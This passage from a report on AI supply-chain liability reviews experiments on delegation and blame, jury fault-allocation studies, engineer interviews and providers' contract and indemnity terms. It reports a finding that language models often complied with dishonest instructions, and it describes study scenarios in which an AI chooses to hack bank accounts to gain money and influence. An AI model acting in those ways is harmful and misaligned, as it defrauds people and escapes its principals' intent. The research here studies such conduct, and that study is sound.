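| Average rating | Mayor | Service unit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the decline | 4.19 | 4.73 |
| Responsible for the improvement | 4.33 | 4.75 |
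| Should face sanctions for the decline | 4.31 | 4.79 |
| Should receive a reward for the improvement | 3.51 | 4.10 |

People held the unit that did the work more responsible than the mayor who oversaw it, but only by about half a point. They also supported sanctions more strongly than rewards. They gave the mayor slightly more responsibility for success than for failure.

The experiment did not vary whether the mayor had delegated the work, so it can't show that delegation reduced blame. It does suggest that blaming one party need not excuse another. Among people who read about the decline, each extra point of responsibility they gave the mayor was associated with 0.60 points more support for sanctioning the mayor. Each extra point they gave the service unit was also associated with 0.15 points more support for sanctioning the mayor. Some of this may only reflect people who rate everything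 highly. But unlike Bartling and Fischbacher's recipients, these participants did not have a fixed amount of punishment to divide, and they did not treat blame as fixed either.

### Blame for a machine's mistake

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm. They gave 149 people at a German university ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The affected participants could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

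On average, they rewarded people even for failures, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. After a wrong answer, those who had delegated to a person received about 10 cents more than those who had relied on their own work, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had delegated to the algorithm received about 44 cents more, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

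Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, but the evidence is weak. The important comparison is between 44 cents and 10 cents, and a rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that difference.

The result also seems to conflict with Bartling and Fischbacher's, since their deciders shifted less blame to a die than to a person. Different motives may explain this. Bartling and Fischbacher's deciders stood to gain 4 points from an unfair split, so rolling a die looked like a way to get the money without choosing the unfair split themselves. Feier and colleagues' participants gained nothing from a wrong answer, so using the algorithm could have been an honest attempt to get a better one. People might therefore blame a clinic less for harm from dosing software if it bought the software to reduce errors than if it bought it only to cut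 staff.

### Shifted punishment and changed conduct

People who can escape punishment by delegating don't necessarily behave worse. In Bartling and Fischbacher's games with punishment, the option to delegate changed who took the blame but left recipients about as well off. 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split when deciders could delegate, and 38% when they could not.

Delegation can also make people behave more selfishly when there is no punishment to avoid. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people either repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that this happens because both sides feel less responsible. The person who hires the agent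 has not made the selfish choice, and the agent feels that they are only carrying out orders.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found a similar change with machines in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they made the report themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it.

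- When they wrote explicit rules saying what the machine should report for each roll, about 75% were honest.
- When they only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, just 12–16% were honest.

Choosing example data to train the machine also led to more cheating. In both this condition and the goal-setting one, people could get a dishonest report without explicitly asking for one. The pattern was the same whether people had to delegate or chose to.

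In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for large language models and for human agents. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions on cheating in that particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

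Feier and colleagues' participants did not appear to delegate to avoid blame. When the delegate was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Delegating to a machine may therefore attract less blame without anyone exploiting this, at least while people don't know about it.

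This distinction affects which remedy would help. If companies hand off decisions to avoid paying for harm, making them liable for what the next company does should discourage it. If their staff feel less responsible for an outcome they never specified, liability may not be enough. Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that requiring people to write down exactly what they want a system to do could also help. B might have hesitated if its engineers had been required to write "give doses without checking them" instead of training the model to satisfy customers.

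### From small stakes to firms

The sums in these games are small. Bartling and Fischbacher's participants took home about 23 francs in the sessions with punishment, and Oexl and Grossman's about $11. Larger stakes might make people judge more carefully or make them angrier. The experiments can't show which, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much blame a company would avoid after a serious injury.

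Recipients in the experiments also see who chose, which options each player had and who profited, whereas the patient in the dosing case may not even know that B exists. And an unfair split is a deliberate choice to take money from someone, while most of the failures in the dosing case were careless.

In these experiments, researchers assign the roles at random, and an intermediary cannot refuse the job. Oexl and Grossman's intermediaries also underestimated how much punishment they would receive. A company that takes on risky work can consult a lawyer, charge more or demand an indemnity, so it may be harder to use as a scapegoat. But it may also be a start-up like B, which could not pay a court judgment and so has little to lose by accepting the blame.

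The law can also override the instincts that these games measure. D is vicariously liable, so it cannot avoid paying by showing that its nurse chose the dose. The delegation games also have only one hand-off each, so no player had to decide whom to punish after a decision had passed through three companies and each had changed it a little.

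## Experiments on AI harms: how people divide fault

People sometimes blame an AI system for an injury even though it cannot pay damages. If jurors do this, the system's share of the fault must go to someone else before a court can decide who pays. In several recent experiments, researchers described harms involving AI and asked people how responsible each party was. Most of the cases are invented and no real money is at stake, but they resemble the dosing case more closely than the delegation games do.

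### Mock jurors and the AI system

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors. Participants first learned a simplified legal test. Someone was at fault only if they had failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without that failure, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four cases. In every case, a victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both the person who used an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it.

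The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned which liability rules applied and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator on the screen showed how much each defendant might have to pay.

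In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of their two cases. They did so much more often in some cases than in others.

| Case | What happened | Answers giving the AI system some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan shared fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them made with AI. A scammer played one to the influencer's husband, who paid a ransom without checking. | 15.6% |
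| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. He ignored the AI system's warning to see a doctor. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for other users. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website. It deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared. | 37.1% |

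Nguyen and colleagues wrote the first two cases so that the company's product did not contribute to the harm. Fasting, not the diet, damaged the man's kidneys, and nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI recording. Participants therefore blamed the AI system mostly when it had done something harmful.

Participants disagreed about whether the AI system's fault was also the company's. In the data-loss case, one participant gave the system 65% of the fault and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company had no direct part in the deletion. Another gave the system 35% but thought it could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it to.

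### Where the AI system's fault goes

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user once the system can't bear it. Three participants show why this leakage can be counted in two ways. In the manuscript case, all three first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The table shows how they divided the fault in the second phase and what the victim could collect if the court deducted the victim's share and each defendant owed only its own.

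| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Victim collects if both defendants can pay | Victim collects if only the company can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under one way of counting leakage, the company should take over all of the AI system's fault, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The company's share should then rise from 40% to 55%, as it did in the first participant's answer. By this standard, fault leaked in the other two participants' answers.

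The other way takes into account that three shares now have to add up to 100%. If a participant's view of the three parties has not changed, each share should grow in proportion. Redistributing 15% means multiplying each share by 100/85, which raises the company's 40% to about 47%. The second participant did this, so by this standard only the third participant's answer leaked.

| Where the fault went | Company should absorb it all | Shares should grow in proportion |
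|---|---|---|
| To the victim only | 23 answers | 10 answers |
| To the user only | 31 | 13 |
| To both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

Both counts exclude very small changes. The second also excludes two answers that assigned all the fault to the AI system, because the other parties' shares were zero and could not be scaled up.

The 73% figure is useful for comparing jurors' decisions with a rule that holds companies responsible for their AI systems. It includes people who only scaled up their first answer, so it isn't the share who turned against the victim or the user. The 27% figure is better evidence of a real shift, but some of those participants may only have changed their minds on a second reading. The experiment can't rule this out because none of them answered the question again with the AI system still included.

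Shifting fault from the companies to the user hurts the victim only if the user can't pay, but shifting it to the victim reduces the compensation however rich the defendants are. Nguyen and colleagues don't establish why people shift fault to the victim, but they cite Valerie Hans's earlier finding that jurors in civil cases were more suspicious of injured individuals than of corporations.

### Telling jurors what follows from their findings

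Under some liability rules, one percentage point of fault can decide whether a victim receives everything or nothing. Nguyen and colleagues tested four of these in the third phase:

- **Contributory negligence:** a victim with any fault gets nothing.
- **A 50% bar:** a victim with at least half the fault gets nothing.
- **Joint and several liability:** a defendant with any fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed.
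- **Joint and several liability with a 51% threshold:** only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay everything.

About two thirds of the participants learned about one of these threshold rules. Jurors in that group who cared more about the outcome than the facts could have moved their answers across the threshold to help the victim. The other participants learned only about rules under which payments change gradually with fault.

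Among participants who learned about a threshold, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, who did not know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 answers (2.3%) crossed them. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. When Nguyen and colleagues combined them, they estimated that learning about a threshold made an outcome on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

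None of the participants who crossed a threshold gave the money as their reason. One raised the company's fault in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had assured the user that the data would be safe. This assurance was not in the story. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before.

This is reassuring for anyone who worries that jurors would invent fault to get a victim paid. Nguyen and colleagues use it to support a special liability rule for generative AI. But many answers were too far from a threshold to test the idea well. For contributory negligence, fewer than a quarter were in the range they had chosen as suitable.

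The test of joint and several liability was better. In 58 answers, the company had no fault at the end of the second phase, and giving it 1% would have let the victim collect all the damages from it. Only two participants gave it any. However, those 58 answers came from the two cases in which the company's product had not contributed to the harm, so a juror would have had to ignore the facts to blame it. Participants also decided alone and didn't know which defendants could afford to pay. A real jury that could see an injured patient, a bankrupt start-up and a rich developer might be more tempted to give the developer some fault.

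### Who chose the harmful act

Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to make the shares add up to 100%, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) avoided this by having participants rate each party separately from 0 to 100. Its five studies, with participants in the United Kingdom and the United States, were all based on a story about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts.

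In the first study, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own to do this by hacking. On average, the 50 participants rated the system 80.4 and the user 42.2 for causing the losses. Blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the system and 45.0 for the user.

The second study varied who chose the hacking. When the user explicitly ordered it, the result reversed, and the user scored higher than the AI system on both causation (82 to 62) and blame (87 to 47). When the AI system chose the hacking, it again scored higher than the user on both measures. It made no further difference if the system had also set its own goal, by deciding that money would increase its influence. Participants seem to have cared much more about who chose the harmful act than about who first had the idea of getting money.

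The third study swapped the roles, so the AI system gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Together with the second study, it shows how much people blame a human versus an AI system for doing the same thing.

| What the party did | Blame if a person did it | Blame if the AI system did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Followed an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asked for money without mentioning hacking | 50 | 26 |
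| Chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more in every row. The gap was largest for following an order, probably because a person can refuse and participants assumed that an AI system mostly can't. Carro and Lagnado also attribute the pattern to how much autonomy people think each party has.

Stories about deliberate hacking are a poor guide to whether people would blame the software more than the nurse in the dosing case, which was an accident. The nurse, like the user in the first study, made a harmless request and got a harmful result. But the nurse also broke a rule about checking doses, and the model made a mistake with units rather than deliberately committing a crime.

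### Adding a developer and dividing the machine

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study added the company that developed the AI system. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system even though its own tests showed the system could suggest ways to attack banks. In the other, the AI system chose the hacking, and the developer had failed to test the system properly.

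The fifth study left the developer out and described the AI system as two parts. A language model interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. The next table shows average blame in the versions where the AI system chose to hack.

| Version of the story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI system only (second study) | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
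| Developer added (fourth study) | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI system in two parts (fifth study) | 28 | Language model 70, agentic tool 79 | Not mentioned |

When the story included a developer, the user's blame fell by 13 points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The AI system's blame fell by 5 points, which was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the machine. Their analysis only weakly supports this, because the difference between the two falls was not significant either. The comparison also uses separate groups of participants who read slightly different stories. In the fourth study, the user left the AI system unsupervised while shopping, which should have increased the user's blame.

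When the user had ordered the hacking, adding the developer left the user's blame at about 87. So another party's negligence may reduce the blame on someone who made a careless request, but it doesn't seem to reduce the blame on someone who intended the harm.

The developer received about the same blame whether it had ignored its test results (78) or failed to test properly (82). Participants thought a developer with bad test results was better able to foresee the harm (81) than one that hadn't tested properly (62). If this holds more widely, a company like A couldn't escape public blame by not testing its models, although people might think it was less able to predict the injury.

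Dividing the AI system into two parts lowered the user's blame more than adding the developer did. Participants rated each party separately, so having more parties to rate did not require them to blame the user less. They may have felt that the user mattered less in a more complicated process. Carro and Lagnado also report that the division lowered the AI system's causation rating from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone, and the average for the two parts is 73.5, so the fall is probably smaller than it appears.

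The agentic tool received about 9 points more blame than the language model when the AI system chose to hack, and about as much blame as the language model when the user ordered the hacking. In a real product, one company might supply the language model and another the software that acts on its output. The result might mean people would blame the second company more, though participants rated two pieces of software and weren't told who made either.

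### Seeing a mind in the machine

People might blame an AI system more, and its makers less, if it seems to have a mind of its own. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this in three studies. In the first, 180 people read about AI systems that had, for example, shown violent videos to children. They divided responsibility among the AI system, its programmer, the company and the government.

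The AI system received 8% of the fault on average, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company. People who saw more of a mind in the system gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. This was only a correlation, so in the other two studies Joo gave some participants a description that made the AI system seem human. One version described it as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog.

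| Study | Party | Plain description | Human-like description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: separate ratings from 1 to 7 | AI system | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Second: separate ratings from 1 to 7 | Company | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Third: shares of 100% | AI system | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Third: shares of 100% | Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |

The human-like description increased blame of the AI system in both studies. The company's blame fell only when the shares had to add up to 100%. When participants could rate everyone separately, it rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. The fall in the third study was significant only because Joo used a one-tailed test (p = 0.045) instead of the more usual two-tailed test. Giving a product a friendly name and personality may therefore lead people to blame the product more, but there is little evidence that this protects the company that sells it.

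Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI system and seeing a mind in it. They asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the ones in the cases, which may explain the difference.

### The moral crumple zone

These results all bear on the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame for a wider failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes a 2019 paper in which Elish explains how this happened to a pilot after an accident. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification process recognised, and no certification covered how pilots and automation work together, so officially only the pilot could have failed.

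*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that companies can create the same problem with AI by putting a "human in the loop", which makes the user liable while the provider disclaims any harm further down the chain. D's rule about verifying doses could have this effect, because it made any wrong dose partly a nurse's fault.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best experimental support for Elish's idea. In four studies with about 1,800 people, participants read about a bank employee whose team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The employee worked with either an AI system or another person, and nothing in the story showed which of the two was at fault. Participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other team member was an AI system,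 even when they imagined themselves as the employee. This was apparently because they thought the AI system had less autonomy than a human colleague.

Using AI doesn't seem to excuse a careless user either. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. In the harmful version of their story, a user called Robin writes a blog post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post is full of disinformation, and Robin skims it and publishes it.

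Personalising the model made no significant difference to how much participants blamed Robin in three of the countries. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model than the unpersonalised one, but the difference was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' attitudes and experience. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing the post without one. Using AI made no significant difference to blame in the United States or China.

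Other results are evidence against the crumple zone. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults a story about a legal decision that turned out badly. In one version, AI only searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer made the recommendation. In another, AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could change. In the third, AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

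| What the AI system did | Human reviewer's responsibility (1 to 7) | AI system's responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Organised documents | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Made a recommendation | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The reviewer's rating fell as the reviewer's role shrank, which suggests that people don't always blame the nearest human. Still, a reviewer who did little more than confirm a machine's work received a substantial rating of 3.9. The three versions changed several things at once, including the reviewer's authority and chances to intervene, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered. Liu and Li also left out 18 potential participants, and the surviving records don't include the reason.

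Findings on cars are also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

These results support a weaker version of Elish's idea. People consider how much choice the nearest human had rather than blaming that person automatically, and Carro and Lagnado's fourth study suggests that they may blame a user less when they learn that a developer was careless. But participants learned this from the researchers. After a real accident, the public may hear about the nurse on the first day and about A's test results years later, if at all. A crumple zone could form because the companies' failings are hidden, even if people would judge fairly with all the facts.

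Blame leakage is also broader than the crumple zone because it can reach people who weren't operating the system. By the stricter count, fault moved to the user in 16 of Nguyen and colleagues' 95 answers and to the victim in 13. A hospital patient, for example, may lose compensation if jurors think a sensible patient would have asked about the dose.

### Who should pay, and which company

People may blame one party and still want another to pay. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. That is reasonable when a user made a mistake with a product that someone else could have made safer. The finding also suggests that surveys of blame don't reliably show what compensation people would support.

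*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports two surveys, each of 200 people, about bail decisions made with the help of AI. Participants assigned blame and liability equally to AI systems and to humans.

None of these experiments shows how people would divide fault among A, B, C and D. Nguyen and colleagues' cases have one company that both develops and deploys the AI system. Carro and Lagnado include a developer and a user but no company between them. Joo separates the programmer and the AI management team from the company, but these are all parts of one business. Earp and colleagues' personalised model is fine-tuned, but participants rated only Robin.

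Two other surveys have similar limits. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers "the AI system's developer or deployer" as a single answer. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, a language model called "Dr. A.I." gives dangerous health advice, a story unusually close to the dosing case. Participants rated the AI system, the company that created it and the patients, so there was again only one company to blame.

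People can distinguish between companies when asked to. In Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), only 12% of 1,000 American adults ranked the platform that hosted harmful AI-generated political content as the party most responsible for it. But a platform that hosts a post has a different role from an integrator that builds a product. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how people divide fault among a developer, a fine-tuner, an integrator and a deployer.

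Nguyen and colleagues leave out the split between developer and deployer because both are usually corporations, which can settle it by contract before or after the harm. Their example is Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on a model from OpenAI. Two large companies can probably manage this, but the argument is less convincing for a start-up like B, whose promise to pay would be worth very little.

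The split can also matter to the victim. Suppose a jury gives B 40% of the fault for the patient's $1,000,000 loss, and each party owes only its own share. B owes $400,000 but can pay only $50,000, so the patient is left $350,000 short. If the jury instead gives B 10% and adds the other 30% to A's share, the patient is left $50,000 short.

A fairly simple experiment could start to fill the gap. Researchers could show one group a version of the dosing case with four separate companies, and another group a version in which a single company trained the model, fine-tuned it, built the application and ran the clinic. If the first group assigned less fault to the four companies combined than the second group assigned to the single company, and more to the nurse or the patient, that would be direct evidence that dividing the work among companies weakens accountability.

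## Interviews and contracts: who in the chain knows, controls and pays

In the experiments on blame, researchers told participants what each party had done, but the people who build AI products often know much less about the other companies involved. Interviews with engineers show how this affects what they feel responsible for, and contracts show which company has agreed to pay if something goes wrong.

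### Engineers who see harm as someone else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who developed AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. Most large software consists of modules, self-contained parts that other engineers can use without knowing how they work inside. This lets a team build something that none of its members fully understands. Widder and Nafus found that this division into modules also encouraged engineers to treat harm as a problem for another part of the chain.

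The interviewees acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought someone else should deal with it. One compared himself to the maker of a pipe-making machine whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. Another had built a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because it came from an open-source project. He also thought that any client who deployed a translation service would be responsible for biased output.

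Employers often divided the work in ways that reinforced this. One engineer said his working week included no time for responsible AI. Teams commonly had contractors write model cards, documents that describe a model's uses and limits. Another participant knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of them once there were thousands.

The same habits would explain much of the dosing case. An engineer at A could think that whoever built a medical product should handle unit errors, while an engineer at B could assume that A had already handled them.

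Some engineers did act on their concerns. One removed parts of a face-detection tool that would have made it easy to adapt for identifying people. A client asked another engineer's team to track garment workers, some of whom appeared in the client's videos from six in the morning until nine at night. The team kept putting the job off until the client gave up. Two participants described companies cancelling contracts over ethical concerns, in one case after news reports about what the customer was doing. These engineers and managers had usually seen the people affected, or feared for their own or their company's reputation.

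Widder and Nafus's 27 interviews can show how engineers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. They recruited participants partly through existing contacts and referrals, and finished the study before ChatGPT appeared. They also had no comparison group of engineers who built whole products within one company, so the engineers' attitude to responsibility may owe more to other causes, such as pressure to make money, than to working on separate modules. But *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) also found that developers passed the main responsibility to users, although one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

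### The accountability horizon

Even an engineer who wants to take responsibility may not be able to find out where the product goes. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI products as the work of several companies connected by flows of data. An application sends a request to another company's model, which may run on a third company's computers, and then passes the answer on. The flow can change from one use to the next. For example, a service that scans video might send an image to a second company for identification only if it detects a face.

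A company usually knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who they deal with in turn. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what it can see the "accountability horizon". Faults can easily cross this horizon, as in their example of universities that buy exam-monitoring software from one company, which relies on Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works badly for some groups of students, the monitoring will too, and the students and the university may not know where the fault began.

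Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no company knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risks reliably. They infer this from how the services work rather than from measurements of how much companies can see. Companies can also find out more than they initially know. C could have asked B which model B had started from, then looked for A's technical document. C's limited view of the chain explains why it didn't know about the unit errors, but doesn't show that it made a reasonable effort to find out.

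Outsiders can see even less. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the connections from public documents. They started with 36 major model providers, searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract the relationships they described. More than 13,000 documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, yielded about 9,700 organisations, of which about 4,500 remained after the researchers dropped those that appeared fewer than three times.

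The map shows how widely companies supply each other with models, computing power, data and money. It doesn't count how many products contain each model, and it misses private deals. Its coverage is best around the large providers, so a patient's lawyer could probably use it to learn about A, but a small fine-tuner like B might never have appeared in the news.

### Tracing one wrong dose

After the injury in the dosing case, each company holds part of the evidence.

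| Party | What it can observe | What it would need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| D, deployer | The patient's real weight, the dose and the injury | C's record of the request to the model and the answer |
| C, integrator | What the nurse typed, what the software sent and what came back | D's report of the injury and the real weight; B's test results |
| B, fine-tuner | Its training data and tests, and the requests if it runs the model | C's record; the real weight; A's tests for unit errors |
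| A, developer | Its own tests, and the requests if the model runs on its service | C's record; the real weight; details of B's training |

Suppose the patient weighs 150 pounds, or 68 kilograms, but the model calculates a dose for 150 kilograms, which is 2.2 times the correct dose. If A or B saw only the number 150 and the dose, the answer would look correct. They would need D to report that the patient weighed 68 kilograms before they could see the error.

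The next piece of evidence is C's record of the request. If C's software sent "150 pounds", the model misread the unit. If the software sent only "150", without the unit, even a perfect model might have got the dose wrong.

If the model misread the unit, investigators would want to know whether the fault came from A's model or B's training. They could ask A's original model and B's version the same questions many times, since a model's answers to the same question can vary. A's model would refuse to calculate doses, so the questions would have to involve pounds and kilograms in other ways. If A's model made unit errors 2% of the time and B's made them 10% of the time, B's training probably made the fault worse.

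This investigation is possible only if the companies kept the right records and the right version of each model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds few standards for keeping records across AI supply chains, which makes it easier for each company to redirect blame. Contracts can also require companies to delete records. OpenAI promises business customers that it will delete their content within 30 days of the end of an agreement, unless the law requires it to keep the data or the customer agrees otherwise. This protects privacy but could destroy evidence of an error that nobody has noticed yet. Unless C has a legal duty to share its records, D may need C's cooperation or a court order to get them.

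Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, widen the existing gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know. If an agent looked up the patient's weight, chose a formula and ordered the drug, investigators would need a record of every step, not just the final dose. The record would have to include steps that used other companies' software.

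### What the providers' contracts say about harm

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on what either side owes the other | The fees paid in the previous 12 months | The amount paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Exceptions to that limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the customer's bills |
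| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Claims the provider covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers for the provider | Those about data that the customer or its users put in, or about prohibited uses | Those about the customer's application or content, or about uses that break the agreement |
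| Customer's duties | Decide whether outputs suit the use and need human review; warn users to check facts | Check that outputs are accurate and suitable; take sole responsibility for using them |

The January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement kept the 12-month limit, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. Both companies also generally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits.

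The contracts differ most in their indemnities. OpenAI's wording requires a customer to cover claims related to its application even if the customer followed all the rules. Anthropic's wording is narrower, but it includes claims about what users typed, which could involve many accidents. Neither provider promises to cover a customer whose application injures someone.

Google's indemnities have the same gap. Google Cloud describes one for the data it used to train its models and another for the content they generate, but both cover only intellectual property claims. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* includes a version of the second that excludes customers who retrained a Google model on data they had no right to use. Customers offered an "AI indemnity" may therefore think they have more protection than they do. A clinic that uses a model to calculate doses, for example, has much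 more to fear from an injury claim, which neither indemnity covers, than from a copyright claim.

Limits on liability like these are fairly typical of the industry. TermScout, which compares contracts, reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability, but only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Smaller ones usually receive a standard contract, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, so they have little chance to negotiate the kind of bargain economists describe.

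Providers also restrict what customers may do. ConductAtlas records that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities to cover AI agents explicitly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) rule out diagnosis and treatment as intended uses. Yet OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, and the terms require users of that product to verify the information and exercise independent professional judgement about patients. Users of OpenAI's agents are also responsible for the actions the agents take on their behalf.

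Rules like these might persuade a company such as C to add a check, or not to build a dosing application at all. They also let the provider argue after an accident that it never intended the model for that use. But the argument is weak if the provider knows about the use and keeps accepting payment for it.

### Moving the cost between companies

Suppose the patient recovers the full $1,000,000 from D, which pays C $60,000 a year for the application. If their contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, like those above, D can recover at most $60,000 from C under the contract and must bear the other $940,000 itself or find someone else to pay. C might argue that the payment to the patient was an indirect loss, so it owes D nothing.

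Suppose instead that the patient recovers the full amount from A, and that B had agreed to an indemnity like OpenAI's. A could ask B for the whole $1,000,000, because the 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities. But B has only $50,000, so A would still bear $950,000. If A had been negligent, it might not get the $50,000 either, since some American courts won't apply an indemnity to a company's own negligence unless the wording clearly covers it.

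The patient receives $1,000,000 in both examples. The contracts can determine which company ends up paying, but they can't reduce what the companies owe the patient. A contract generally binds only the parties that agree to it, and the patient never agreed to limit anyone's liability. D isn't a party to the contract between A and B either, so the limit in that contract would not prevent D from asking A for a contribution.

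These contract terms can still affect the patient indirectly. An indemnity from a company that couldn't pay a judgment may give its supplier a false sense of security, and a low limit on liability gives a company less reason to protect its customers from losses. Anthropic and OpenAI also require arbitration, which is usually private, for most disputes with business customers. If A and B argued in arbitration about who had caused the unit errors, the public might never learn what either had known.

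### Insurance for AI

Insurance often determines whether a company can pay what it owes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One lets an insurer exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. If C's $300,000 of cover had a similar exclusion, C might have little to pay the patient with. The exclusions are optional, so we can't tell from their introduction how many businesses have lost cover.

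Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched one for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a model first, and the policy can pay if its performance later deteriorates. That would suit a company worried about a bad update, but B's model confused units from the start. The assessment might have helped B more than the policy, if it included questions in pounds.

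### Hosted models and downloaded models

A developer can offer a model as a service, with customers sending requests to computers the developer controls. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers.

| | Model on the developer's service | Downloaded weights |
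|---|---|---|
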